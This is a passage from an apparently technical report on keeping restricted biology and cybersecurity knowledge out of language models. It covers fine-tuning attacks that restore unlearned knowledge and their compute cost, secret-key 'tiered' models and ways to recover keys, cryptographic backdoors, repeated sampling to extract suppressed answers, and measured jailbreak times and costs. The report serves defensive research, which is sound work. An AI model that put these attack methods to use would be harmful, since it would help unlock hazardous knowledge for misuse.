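| 5 billion | 249 million | 0.2% |

The compute ratio is a share of the reference model's training. If the attacker has $b$ tokens and the reference model read $n$ tokens on the subject, then as a rough guide the attack can raise the ratio by about

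$$\Delta\mathrm{CR}\approx\frac{b}{n},$$

assuming that a token teaches as much in fine-tuning as in pretraining. This gives 0.22 for the smallest model and 0.002 for the largest, even if both are equally easy to retrain. The real gains will differ, since the attacker reuses the sample and the models have learned different amounts beforehand, but the direction is clear. To face an attack of the same relative size as the smallest model did, the 5-billion-parameter model would have needed about 54 million tokens.

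Roland and colleagues note that the sample's shrinking share is one reason for the trend. It can't fully explain how little knowledge the larger models have after an attack, because their ratio on removed subjects also fell before any fine-tuning.

Keeping the sample fixed can be defended because a real attacker's collection of virology papers does not grow with the target model, so the test suits an attacker who is short of data. However, larger models tend to learn more from each example, which would help an attacker. Shilov and colleagues raise this tendency as a reason to worry about even a few hazardous texts that slip past a filter. The scaling results show that half a million tokens have less effect as models get bigger, but not how much more data an attacker would need.

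### What happened to REX's removable experts

REX moves restricted knowledge in a finished mixture-of-experts model into new experts, deletes them, and uses RMU to hide what remains. Jin and colleagues report that 250 million tokens of further training raised a REX-treated Qwen3.5 model's accuracy on WMDP biology from 32.4% to 42.8%, while the same training raised a copy unlearned with RMU from 44.1% to 78.3%. But they put the removable experts back before training the REX model and deleted them again afterwards. That is REX's usual procedure for training before release, so these results don't show whether REX withstands fine-tuning after release.

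This procedure is sensible for a developer who wants to turn a base model into an assistant before releasing it, but someone who downloads the public model can't follow it because they don't have the experts. Jin and colleagues also gave the same training to the public model alone, which is the more relevant test. The table gives accuracy on WMDP biology in per cent.

| Model | REX before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned with the experts, then without them | Fine-tuned without the experts | Experts deleted, no RMU, no fine-tuning |
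|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 32.4 | 42.8 | 63.0 | 62.9 |
| Intern-S2 | 29.6 | 55.0 | 64.6 | 64.3 |
| Gemma 4 | 33.6 | 41.3 | 55.7 | 70.2 |

Fine-tuning the public model alone therefore brought back much more of the knowledge than the headline figure indicates. For Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, the score returned almost exactly to what it had been after the researchers deleted the experts and before they applied RMU. The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning undid RMU's suppression but didn't restore the knowledge removed with the experts. On Gemma 4, it undid only part of the suppression.

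The fine-tuning data consisted of ordinary instructions and answers, and Jin and colleagues had removed the life-science material from it, so the gain came from recovered knowledge. An attacker would add biology texts and could expect to score above 63%. Deleting the experts still helped after fine-tuning. The original models, given the same RMU treatment and then the same fine-tuning, scored 71.5–81.0%, about 16 points higher than the public REX models.

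The cybersecurity results followed the same order, with smaller differences. The three public models rose from 26–29% to about 36% when fine-tuned alone, while those trained with the experts attached ended at 27–34%.

### The attacks in computing time

Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations for every parameter and every token, two to make the prediction and four to work out and apply the correction. If $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens, the total is

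$$C\approx 6ND.$$

For a mixture-of-experts model, $N$ includes only the parameters active for each token, about 3 billion of Qwen3.5's 35 billion. The times below assume one accelerator (a specialised AI chip) performing $4\times10^{14}$ operations a second.

| Test | Tokens | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM, biology text only | 92 million | $1.4\times10^{17}$ | 6 minutes |
| SGTM, with the ordinary text included | 184 million | $2.8\times10^{17}$ | 12 minutes |
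| GRAM at 800 million parameters, one pass | 0.5 million | $2.5\times10^{15}$ | 6 seconds |
| REX on Qwen3.5 | 250 million | $4.5\times10^{18}$ | 3 hours |
| Filtered model of 6.9 billion parameters | 305 million | $1.3\times10^{19}$ | 9 hours |

These times are idealised. O'Brien and colleagues report that their attack took about 17 hours on two accelerators, or 34 accelerator-hours, nearly four times the estimate. At an assumed rental price of $3 per accelerator-hour, that would cost about $100. Pretraining the same model took about $2.3\times10^{22}$ operations by the same formula, so the attack used roughly 1/1,800 as much computation.

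Larger models take more computation to attack, but only in proportion to their number of active parameters. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion active parameters on 305 million tokens would take about $1.8\times10^{20}$ operations, which is five days on one accelerator or 16 hours on eight. The attacker would also need enough memory to hold the model during training. A company, a university group or a well-funded criminal could meet these requirements, so a developer cannot rely on the cost of computation to protect an open-weight model.

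### Data, skill and checking the result

The attacker's larger problem is finding texts to train on. Recovering suppressed knowledge may take only harmless examples, as in the REX experiment, but relearning removed knowledge requires texts that contain it. The researchers who attacked the filtered models already had about 24,000 relevant documents. Published papers can supply much of the general science, but training on them won't provide the unpublished details of a dangerous procedure.

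Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a model on a subject can be less effective than including the same texts in pretraining. They mention this as a reason to give authorised users a model that learned the subject from the start, but an attacker who has to add the subject afterwards faces the same disadvantage.

Restoring removed knowledge also takes some skill. The attacker has to prepare the documents, keep the training stable and avoid damaging the model's other useful abilities. Qi and colleagues found that small differences in how they trained the model determined whether an attack on TAR succeeded. But if the model is open-weight, one skilled person can fine-tune it and share the result with everyone else.

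Checking whether fine-tuning restored the knowledge may be the hardest part for a novice. The researchers could use test questions with expert-written answers to see whether the model had improved after each stage. A novice who asks a retrained model about virology cannot easily tell a correct answer from a fluent mistake, while an expert can check the answers but has less need of the model. The novice could use a public test such as WMDP, but the longest-answer trick shows that a score can rise without real knowledge, and a multiple-choice score does not establish that the model can guide someone through laboratory work.

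These obstacles are harder to measure than computing time, and none of the experiments measured them. Professional researchers fine-tuned the models on well-prepared data, so the results better indicate what a capable team could do than what an untrained individual could.

### Fine-tuning on the provider's computers

Customers of a hosted fine-tuning service never receive the weights, so the provider has several more ways to limit an attack. One is to leave restricted modules out of the copy it trains. With a GRAM model, the provider would switch off or delete the virology module before training begins, and attach it only for customers cleared for virology. Other customers would then start from a model close to one trained on filtered data.

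The provider can also inspect what the customer uploads, which is much more useful when the restricted knowledge is absent from the copy. If the provider has only suppressed the knowledge, harmless uploads can bring it back, and inspecting the data would reveal no problem. In the REX experiment, a model unlearned with RMU regained nearly all its biology knowledge from instructions unrelated to the life sciences. If the knowledge is absent, the customer has to upload the restricted material itself, possibly in very large amounts. In the Wikipedia test, relearning took tens of millions of tokens on one subject, which a provider could hardly overlook. Screening each example separately is not enough, however, because examples that look harmless individually can do harm together.

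Using many accounts would help an attacker less with fine-tuning than with querying. An attacker can combine answers from different accounts, but each fine-tuning job changes only its own copy of the model. Splitting the training data among a hundred accounts would therefore produce a hundred models that have each learned a small part of it.

After training, the provider can test the copy on restricted questions and refuse to serve it if it answers too many correctly. A model can hold knowledge that doesn't show in its answers, so the provider would learn more by first fine-tuning a spare copy on a few restricted examples and testing that, as researchers do when they test unlearning.

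The REX procedure provides little evidence about attacks on a public model, but it could be useful when a provider fine-tunes a model for a customer. The provider could train the customer's copy with the removable experts attached, then delete them before deploying it. On Qwen3.5, this kept accuracy on WMDP biology at 42.8%, compared with 63.0% after training without the experts. If a customer uploaded restricted texts, the experts might absorb part of what the texts taught, and deleting the experts would remove that part. This is an inference, because Jin and colleagues did not include life-science material in the training.

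All these measures depend on the provider keeping control of the weights. If customers can download the finished model, they could continue training it elsewhere on any data, and the provider could not test the later versions.

### Using another open model

An attacker who finds one model hard to retrain can look for another that already has the knowledge. The three open-weight models in the REX experiments scored between 78.9% and 83.4% on WMDP biology before Jin and colleagues modified them, while the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* scored about 50%. Someone who only wanted a high score on that test would download one of the much more knowledgeable models instead of spending 34 accelerator-hours retraining the filtered version of the *Deep Ignorance* model.

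Removing restricted knowledge from an open-weight model therefore has the most effect when no comparable open model has kept it. Similarly, a company's controls on a more capable hosted model can deny attackers the combination of restricted knowledge and the best general ability, but only until an open model without such controls catches up. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 that open-weight models were six to twelve months behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the lag at about four months in May 2026.

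That estimate is for general ability. The lag in a restricted subject could be longer if the developers of open models filtered their training data too. O'Brien and colleagues list several leading developers that mention filtering harmful content, but none had published precise details of what it removed or how it checked the result.

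## Secret keys for models whose weights are public

A developer who publishes a model's weights normally leaves the restricted module out of the file, so authorised users have to get it some other way. Tiered Language Models (TLMs) include everything in the public file, and the only secret is a key that specifies how to rearrange about 5% of the weights. Researchers at McGill University and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, introduced the design in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (June 2026). Without the key, a TLM works as an ordinary language model. An authorised user applies the key to swap certain parts of the network, so that the same weights compute something else. Every copy therefore contains the restricted knowledge, and the protection depends on unauthorised users not finding the arrangement that uses it.

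### Training two arrangements of the same weights

The key is a list of pairs, each consisting of two attention heads or two MLP units from different layers. Applying the key swaps the components in each pair, and applying it again restores the public arrangement. In the model with 180 million parameters, the key swaps two pairs of heads and 878 pairs of MLP units.

A developer can't add such a key to a finished model. When the researchers randomly swapped 5% of the parameters of Qwen-3-8B, an open-weight model, its accuracy on MMLU fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. A TLM therefore has to learn both arrangements during pretraining:

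1. The model predicts ordinary text in the public arrangement and then in the keyed one.
2. The units that the key moves learn only from the keyed pass.
3. All the other parameters learn from both passes, with equal weight.

In the public arrangement, the movable units are still active, but in positions they were not trained for. The public pass cannot adjust them, so the rest of the network learns to predict well despite them. After pretraining, both arrangements are general language models trained on the same public text. The public model will also learn from any restricted texts in that data, so the developer must still filter them out, and this filtering will involve labelling errors.

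Private training comes next. The developer applies the key, freezes everything except the movable units, and trains those on the restricted data. If $\theta_S$ stands for the movable parameters, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_S)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{priv}}}\big[-\log p_K(y\mid x;\theta)\big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pub}}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x;\hat\theta)\,\big\|\,p_0(\cdot\mid x;\theta)\big)\big].$$

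The first term is the ordinary prediction loss of the keyed arrangement $p_K$ on the private data $D_{\text{priv}}$, where $x$ is the preceding text and $y$ the correct next token. The second term compares the public arrangement $p_0$ with a frozen copy of itself from the end of pretraining, with weights $\hat\theta$, on public text $D_{\text{pub}}$. This term is needed because the public model also uses the movable units, so changing them could damage that model or leak private knowledge into its answers. The constant $\beta$ sets how strictly the public model is held to its original behaviour. With a smaller $\beta$, the keyed model learned the private material better, but general behaviour drifted further. The researchers also added a small penalty on the size of the movable parameters.

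### What the keyed models learned and what they cost

The researchers pretrained a 180-million-parameter model on 18 billion tokens of web text and a 650-million-parameter model on 65 billion. They then tested three private abilities. Both models learned Spanish through the key, and the larger one also learned Portuguese. The larger model learned to follow instructions, and the smaller one memorised invented biographies of 400 people. Each time, the keyed arrangement acquired the ability while the public arrangement hardly changed.

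These models are weak. Given the Spanish for "the capital of Spain is", the larger model with its key completed the sentence in correct Spanish, describing the capital as one of the cities in the province of Madrid. Without the key, it repeated fragments of the prompt.

A developer can also define several tiers of access. The researchers gave a 180-million-parameter model three keys and taught it German, Turkish and Spanish in turn. Each tier includes those below it, so a user cleared for Spanish also gets German and Turkish. This suits an organisation with ranked clearances, but not a laboratory that wants to give one person access to virology and another access to cybersecurity. GRAM's modules allow any combination of topics.

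Training in both arrangements at every step roughly doubles the computation needed for pretraining, and the researchers trained the main models this way. In a separate comparison at the smaller size, they ran the keyed pass only once every 20 steps. This added about 5% to the computation, and once the models had trained on Spanish, those with fewer keyed passes did almost as well. The TLM also needed about 6% more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same loss on public text, which brings the total added computation to about 11%.

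The researchers estimate that a compact encoding of the key would take 5.85 KiB for the smaller model and 266 KiB for a model with 100 billion parameters. A LoRA adapter that did equally well on Spanish took 3 MiB, and an adapter with the same share of parameters would take 1.9 GiB for a 100-billion-parameter model.

### Fine-tuning on half of the biographies

Each invented person had an age, occupation, hobby and salary. No two people had the same occupation, hobby or salary, so facts about one person revealed almost nothing about another. The attacker received the public weights and the texts about 200 of the people, fine-tuned all the parameters in the public arrangement, and then tried to get the model to complete sentences about the other 200.

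The researchers ran the same attack on an ordinary model, on a TLM that had never seen the biographies, and on the TLM that had memorised all 400. All three learned the attacker's 200 biographies within a few passes through the data. None gave an exact answer about the other 200, even after 100 passes.

Deeb and Roger used this design to test unlearning, and the TLM did far better than the methods they tested on facts from pretraining. It also did better than password-locked models, which a few good demonstrations can unlock. A plausible reason is that a password-locked model uses the same arrangement of its weights with and without the password, so a small change can switch the hidden ability on. In a TLM, the private ability depends on an arrangement that the attacker never runs during fine-tuning.

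However, the scoring was not very sensitive. Deeb and Roger asked multiple-choice questions with four options, which can detect even weak knowledge of a fact. The TLM had to write the exact answer, and a salary might be any whole number of dollars between 25,000 and 425,000. A model could have become noticeably better at ranking the true salary above false ones and still scored zero.

Like Deeb and Roger's test, this one measures only recovery, not relearning a language or a science from public text. Another of the researchers' experiments suggests that relearning would be easy. They trained an ordinary model of the same size on the same two billion tokens of Spanish, updating the same share of its parameters, and it reached about the same loss on Spanish as the keyed TLM. Someone without the key could presumably do much the same with the public arrangement. A key is therefore better suited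 to protecting facts an attacker cannot find elsewhere, such as a company's records, than virology, which has a large published literature.

### Partial keys

In the second test, the attacker knew some of the swaps. The researchers applied random portions of the key, from 5% to 100%, and averaged the results of 100 draws at each level. Accuracy on the biographies stayed near zero until more than 90% of the key was applied, then rose steeply.

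As with SudoLM, there are far too many possible keys to guess blindly. Even an attacker who knew which MLP units the 180-million-parameter model's key moves would face more than $10^{2400}$ ways of pairing them. But a huge number of possible keys doesn't make a system secure if an attacker can check a guess one part at a time. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about $4\times10^{26}$ keys, yet people solve such ciphers by hand in newspaper puzzles because each correct letter makes the text a little more readable. A TLM's security therefore depends heavily on whether each correct swap measurably improves the model.

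Accuracy is the wrong measure of how much a partial key helps. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* reports the share of correct tokens and the share of exact answers, but both count only the model's first choice. Suppose a partial key raised the probability of the right occupation from one in 400 to one in five. The loss on that word would fall from 5.99 to 1.61, but the score would stay at zero if the model still gave another occupation a higher probability. The paper does not report loss under partial keys, so the steep rise in accuracy may hide steady improvement as more of the key is supplied.

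The swaps in Qwen-3-8B give some reason to suspect this. Swapping 5% of the model's parameters removed much of its ability, but it still scored about twice the level of guessing, and its accuracy depended on how many parameters were swapped. So getting a few swaps wrong doesn't necessarily make a network useless. But Qwen was never trained with its parameters in two arrangements, so a TLM might behave differently.

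### What the sizes of the weights reveal

Private training changes only the movable units, which could make them recognisable. The researchers therefore simulated an attacker who tried to pick out these units by the size of their weights and was told how many to pick. In the biography model, the best attempt found about 54% of them (an F1 score of 54.2%), while random picking would have found roughly 5%.

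The test favoured the attacker, who also knew how the design groups weights into units. But it was very simple, and a more elaborate statistical method might find more. An attacker who found the units would still have to work out which ones are swapped with each other. The researchers consider this the harder problem and cite the partial-key test as evidence, so their confidence depends on the same accuracy scores.

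The signal was slightly weaker in the Spanish model, at 52.0%, and weaker still in the model with three keys, at 41.3%. The researchers attribute the three-key model's weaker signal to training several tiers in turn. It may also be weaker because that model was trained without the penalty on the size of the movable parameters. In the other two models, the movable MLP units tended to be unusually small, as such a penalty would make them. If the penalty contributes to the signal, a developer could easily remove that part by dropping the penalty.

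### Attacks nobody has tried

The researchers offer no cryptographic proof and warn against reading the partial-key result as a formal guarantee. They say they did not try structured searches for the key, analysis of the model's activations, or attacks that combine evidence from the weights with knowledge of the private task. Anyone who downloads the model could try all of these. Li and Kim (2026), in *Position*, argue that claims that this kind of hidden behaviour offers protection should be considered insecure until rigorous, standardised tests support them. The designers' three tests on such small models fall well short of that standard.

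No outside group appears to have published an attack on TLMs, or a replication, since June 2026. The designers have released a series of models with 20 million to 650 million parameters. One of them, McGill-NLP's *TLM-70M*, comes with its key in the same download. It therefore can't be used to keep anything secret, but other researchers can use it to measure how loss changes as more of a key becomes correct.

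### Earlier locks inside networks

The closest forerunner is TrojanNet. Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020) presented it in *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks* as a way for an industrial spy to smuggle out a secret model. They trained an image classifier on one task with its weights in their normal order and on a second task with the weights of each layer shuffled. A network trained this way on two sets of images scored 94.33% on one and 75.15% on the other, compared with 94.45% and 75.14% for networks trained on each set alone. A short password can generate the whole shuffle, so the secret can be much smaller than a list of swaps.

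Guo and colleagues also proved that deciding whether some shuffle makes a given network good at a given task is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. The result is about the hardest cases, which in their proof are artificial models built from logic puzzles. For a lock to be secure, the particular networks that training produces must be hard to open, and the proof does not cover those. The proof also concerns whether an inspector can tell that a secret network exists, which the users of a TLM already know.

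*Dormant Neural Trojans* (2022) used a different kind of key, a small change to the values of the weights that activates the hidden behaviour. Choi's *Secret Coordinates* rearranges open weights. The public model keeps its full function, but it is meant to be easier to edit for people who hold the key.

Cryptographers have shown how a stronger guarantee could work. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) ties hidden behaviour to a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message. Anyone who could trigger the behaviour with new inputs without the key could also forge signatures, which cryptographers have good reason to think is infeasible. This guarantee covers only people who can query the model but not see its weights. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, use the same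 idea to authenticate users, and their proofs have the same limit. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the guarantee to networks whose weights are visible, but only by first scrambling the network with program obfuscation so that nobody can read the secret out of it.

*Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, 2024) describes a cryptographic lock built inside a transformer, the kind of network used for language models. Without the secret, even someone with full access to the weights cannot trigger the hidden behaviour. Draguns et al. acknowledge that such a person might still detect the lock, which would be a problem for someone who needs it to stay secret but not for a developer who announces it. All these constructions protect a behaviour triggered by chosen inputs,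 whereas a TLM has to protect a whole body of learned knowledge, in units that an attacker can read, edit and run in any order.

### Encrypting or withholding a module

A developer could get most of the benefits of a TLM with older tools by publishing a model trained on filtered data, along with an encrypted module for the restricted subject, and giving authorised users the decryption key. A standard 256-bit key takes 32 bytes, far less than a TLM's key, and a nearly correct key is useless. *Deep-Lock* (Alam and Mukhopadhyay, 2020) encrypts every parameter, so its models do not work without the key, whereas encrypting only a module would leave the public with a working model.

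| Method | What the public file contains | What protects the restricted knowledge | What happens after a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLM | Weights that also hold the private ability | The difficulty of finding the arrangement, which nobody has proved | The key works on every copy |
| Encrypted module | A filtered model and an unreadable module | A standard cipher | The key works on every copy |
| Withheld module | A filtered model only | The module's absence from the file | The module works with every copy |
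| Module on the provider's servers | A filtered model only | The provider's security | The provider can cancel a stolen login, but not a stolen module |

The researchers argue for a TLM mainly because it is convenient and open. A single set of weights is simpler to serve than a model with many adapters, because servers work most efficiently when all requests share the same weights. Saving storage is a weaker argument, since the adapter they compare with would add only about 1% to the download. They also argue that outsiders cannot study hidden adapters. A TLM lets outsiders inspect every weight, but without the key they cannot run the private arrangement or test what it does.

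Withholding the module gives the strongest protection before any leak, because the attacker has nothing to attack. An attacker can save a copy of a TLM or an encrypted module and wait for better attacks. This risk is smaller with encryption, because researchers have spent decades attacking the standard ciphers, while a TLM's lock has been public for only a few months.

Ordinary encryption has a weakness when the key is short: a wrong key produces obvious nonsense, so an attacker can reject it at once. In tests on a small image classifier, *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) found that trying every key took much more work when wrong keys produced normal-looking weights. With a full-length key, how the wrong keys look makes no practical difference, because nobody could try more than a tiny fraction of the possible keys.

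### Why a leaked key cannot be revoked

If a customer's password to a hosted model leaks, the provider can cancel it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists revoking access among the controls that a developer loses over any downloaded copy of the weights. A TLM's key works on the downloaded file without a server's permission, so once one person publishes the key, everyone with a copy of the weights can use it indefinitely.

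Changing the key is also expensive, because the network learned to work with one set of swaps during pretraining and a new key requires a new pretraining run. The new key protects only the new model, so the old one stays open. All authorised users of a tier share the same key, so a leaked copy can't be traced to a particular user. The researchers present the key's small size as an advantage, but it also makes the key easy to pass on. The key to a 100-billion-parameter model would be an estimated 266 KiB, small enough to attach to an email.

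Encrypted and withheld modules have the same problem once they reach users. Encrypting the module differently for each customer might help trace a leaked decryption key, but a customer who has decrypted the module can copy it. A developer could also put the key in a protected chip, so that customers can run the restricted part of the model without seeing the key. This approach has not always worked for schemes that disguise weights by rearranging and rescaling them. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, produced close copies of models protected by several such schemes when the attacker also had the public model from which the protected one was made.

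To be able to cancel access, a provider can keep a TLM's key on its own servers and run the keyed arrangement there. Authorised users would then send their questions to the provider, as they do with any hosted model, and could run only the public arrangement on their own machines.

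## Repeated questions, jailbreaks and supplied information

Most users of a hosted model can only send it text. They can repeat questions, try jailbreaks or paste in documents, but how much restricted knowledge they can reach this way depends mainly on whether the parameters used to answer them contain that knowledge.

### Why asking again can work

Most services choose each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can get a different answer each time. Many tests of unlearning instead use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. A model can pass such a test even if it would give the restricted answer once in a hundred random tries. *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that research on memorised text has the same problem, because its usual definition of memorisation counts only what a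 model produces without randomness.

If each independent try succeeds with probability $p$, the probability of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$P=1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p=0.1\%$, a single try almost always fails, but 1,000 tries succeed 63% of the time.

Repeating a question is especially useful against suppression because a model that starts a suppressed answer tends to finish it. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an unlearned model happened to pick the first token of a hidden answer and then became much more confident about the tokens that followed, so the attacker needed luck only at the start. A model that lacks the knowledge has to guess at every step. If an answer has ten steps and the model guesses each from four equally plausible options, it gets all ten right about once in a million tries, so even 1,000 tries would have only about a 0.1%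 chance of producing the full answer.

The formula overestimates the attacker's chance of success, partly because real tries are correlated. The probability $p$ varies between questions, and the attacker doesn't know its value. If the first 200 answers to a question are all wrong, $p$ is probably very low for that question, and the next 200 will probably be wrong too.

The attacker must also recognise a right answer. At $p=0.1\%$, 1,000 tries produce on average one right answer and 999 wrong ones. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but a novice has no quick way to check a laboratory procedure. Taking the most common answer helps only if the right answer appears more often than any particular wrong one, and suppression makes the right answer rare.

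### How much unlearned models leak

Reisizadeh and colleagues put each question to an unlearned model 200 times and estimated how much the most revealing of $k$ answers would give away. They call this measure leak@k. If an answer either reveals the fact or doesn't, and $c$ of the 200 answers reveal it, the estimate for that question is

$$\text{leak@}k=1-\binom{200-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{200}{k}.$$

Leak@$k$ is the chance that at least one of $k$ answers drawn from the 200 reveals the fact. If two of the 200 answers reveal it, leak@100 is 75%.

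In one set of experiments, Reisizadeh and colleagues started with a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model that had been fine-tuned on facts about fictional authors, then applied several unlearning methods to some of those facts. Another model judged whether each answer implied the correct one. The table gives the average leak@k, in per cent, when the Llama model sampled from all possible tokens.

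| Model | 1 try | 16 tries | 128 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8 | 72.3 | 88.6 |
| Retrained without the facts | 16.9 | 44.7 | 62.2 |
| Gradient difference | 26.1 | 65.3 | 83.5 |
| NPO | 20.6 | 55.8 | 74.5 |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9 | 37.3 | 55.2 |
| LoUK | 4.9 | 28.8 | 60.2 |
| RULE | 0.1 | 1.1 | 4.1 |

NPO looks much worse after 128 tries than after one, but so does the model retrained without the facts. That model had nothing to leak, so its successes must be lucky guesses or mistakes by the judge. Some questions, such as those about an author's main subject, have only a few plausible answers. NPO's score of 74.5 is only about 12 points higher than a model without the facts would get.

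Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. The table supports this for gradient difference and NPO. BLUR-NPO and LoUK end slightly below the retrained model, so repeated questions alone do not show that they kept the facts. A single try can still be misleading, since LoUK starts 12 points below the retrained model and ends only 2 points below.

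The figures also show how far the simple formula overshoots. With $p=20.6\%$, it predicts that 16 tries on NPO's model would succeed 97.5% of the time, whereas the measured figure is 55.8%. The average hides large differences between questions. If $p$ were 41.2% for half the questions and zero for the rest, the average would still be 20.6%, but no number of tries would raise the total above 50%. Reisizadeh and colleagues describe the slower growth with

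$$L_k=1-(1-L_1)\,k^{-\gamma},$$

where $L_k$ is the leak after $k$ tries. For NPO, $\gamma$ is 0.223, so each doubling of the number of tries reduces the share that has not yet leaked by about 14%.

RULE, the researchers' own method, samples the model repeatedly during unlearning, adds the revealing answers to the forget set and trains against those as well. After 128 tries its leak was 4.1%, far below the 62.2% of a model that never learned the facts. RULE must therefore have trained the model to avoid either the true answers or specific answers altogether, and the facts could still be in its weights in both cases.

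The researchers also tested unlearned models with 7 billion parameters on WMDP biology. The RMU model's multiple-choice accuracy rose with the number of tries, but this is weak evidence, because random guessing among four options finds the right one within 16 tries 99% of the time. The RMU model also revealed more in free-form answers when the researchers allowed more randomness, which is better evidence. An NPO model revealed nothing in free-form answers, but only because it wrote gibberish.

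The leak depended heavily on how the service picks tokens. A setting called top-p limits the choice to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share. When that share was 20%, the leak on the invented authors hardly grew with the number of tries. A provider could therefore weaken this attack by restricting top-p, though answers would vary less. Users could probably restore some of that variety by rewording the question.

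### How long jailbreaks take

Most jailbreak measurements record how long skilled people took to find one. Many come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In May 2024, it reported that four widely used chatbots complied with harmful requests 90–100% of the time when its testers repeated simple attacks five times, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*.

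The strongest safeguards have since become harder to beat. In its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that jailbreaking the later one for biological misuse took 40 times as long. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours. AISI had still found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, for every system it had tested.

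Jailbreak times vary widely between models, so a comparison of two is weak evidence about the rest. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, said that the latest models from some providers took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and those from others about five hours. Companies concentrate their defences on a few kinds of misuse, and for other harmful requests his team needed about 10 minutes.

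In 2026, the same team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI had announced in February that it could also generate universal jailbreaks automatically, even against the best-defended systems.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, measured the cost of finding a jailbreak instead of the time it takes. It ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 guided by experts against each of four models, using only public methods. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its July announcement, puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at about \$58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and \$278 for Google's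 Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol after more than \$14,200 of searching.

The formula for repeated tries helps to interpret that failure. If 0.3% of the random attacks worked, 1,000 of them would include at least one success 95% of the time. Finding none therefore suggests that fewer than about 0.3% work against those two models. This estimate does not cover unpublished methods, and AISI's testers develop their own methods.

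Resistance can also fall from one version to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the company saw "regressions in jailbreak resistance" and then adjusted the conditions under which its two new models refuse high-risk requests.

Six hours of expert work is a serious obstacle for a casual user but a smaller one for a group that can hire an expert. Whoever finds a universal jailbreak can also share it with others. The provider can block the jailbreak if it learns of it and still controls the model.

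All these figures are for refusals and classifiers, which restrict access to knowledge the model still has. No one appears to have published a comparable test of a model with its restricted module switched off, so it is unknown how many hours, if any, such a control would add.

The closest evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models with 16 solved questions in the prompt and, separately, with an automatically generated jailbreak. The filtered models resisted these attacks well, especially when they had to rate each possible answer without seeing the others. On multiple-choice questions with solved examples, they leaked less than the unfiltered model but more than models with circuit breaking. Combining filtering with circuit breaking made them robust to the solved examples too. These were small models without conversational training, and nobody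 spent hours devising attacks for them, so the results provide little evidence about a commercial assistant.

### Why a prompt cannot activate an absent module

A prompt changes the numbers that flow through a network but not its parameters or the operator's switches. When GRAM's operator switches a module off, the network multiplies that module's output by zero, so neither rewording nor repeating a question can make the module contribute to the answer. Refusal training gives no such guarantee, because the parameters that could produce the restricted answer stay active.

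The guarantee depends on what controls access. A password-locked model takes its password from the prompt, so the right text unlocks it by design. In REX, deleting the removable experts prevents a prompt from reaching them. If a developer instead left them in place and relied on the router to avoid them, a prompt might still steer tokens towards them, because the router also responds to the text.

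Rauba and colleagues draw a similar distinction for their least-privilege scheme, which replaces a weight matrix with a sum of simpler pieces:

$$W(g)=\sum_{i=1}^{g}B_iA_i.$$

Here $B_i$ is a column of one matrix, $A_i$ a row of another, and $g$ the level of privilege for the request. At a low level, the computation leaves out the later pieces, whatever the prompt contains. A filter on the model's answers acts only after the full model has run, and Rauba and colleagues note that repeated sampling can still reach the ability behind the filter. But their pieces are not labelled by subject, so limiting $g$ guarantees a smaller computation but not the removal of a particular subject.

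### What the rest of the model can still provide

Switching off a module doesn't remove restricted knowledge stored elsewhere in the model. In GRAM, some restricted texts also update the core, as can mislabelled texts. A jailbreak or many repeated questions might draw out what the core learned from them. Roland and colleagues found that the core predicts restricted texts about as well as a filtered model does, but an average over many texts could hide a few facts that the core learned well.

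Leak@k would be a good way to look for such facts. A researcher could put the same restricted questions to a filtered model and to a GRAM model with the module off, sampling each 200 times. If GRAM's score rose faster, its core would contain information that the filtered model lacks.

Even a model with no traces of a removed subject can work out some things about it from related subjects. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with animals. Suppose a model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big, has stripes and gallops. A developer then removes the concept of a tiger perfectly. The model still knows what cats and stripes are, and it needs the concept of stripes to understand zebras. A user can get the model to reason about tigers again by describing a tiger as a big striped cat.

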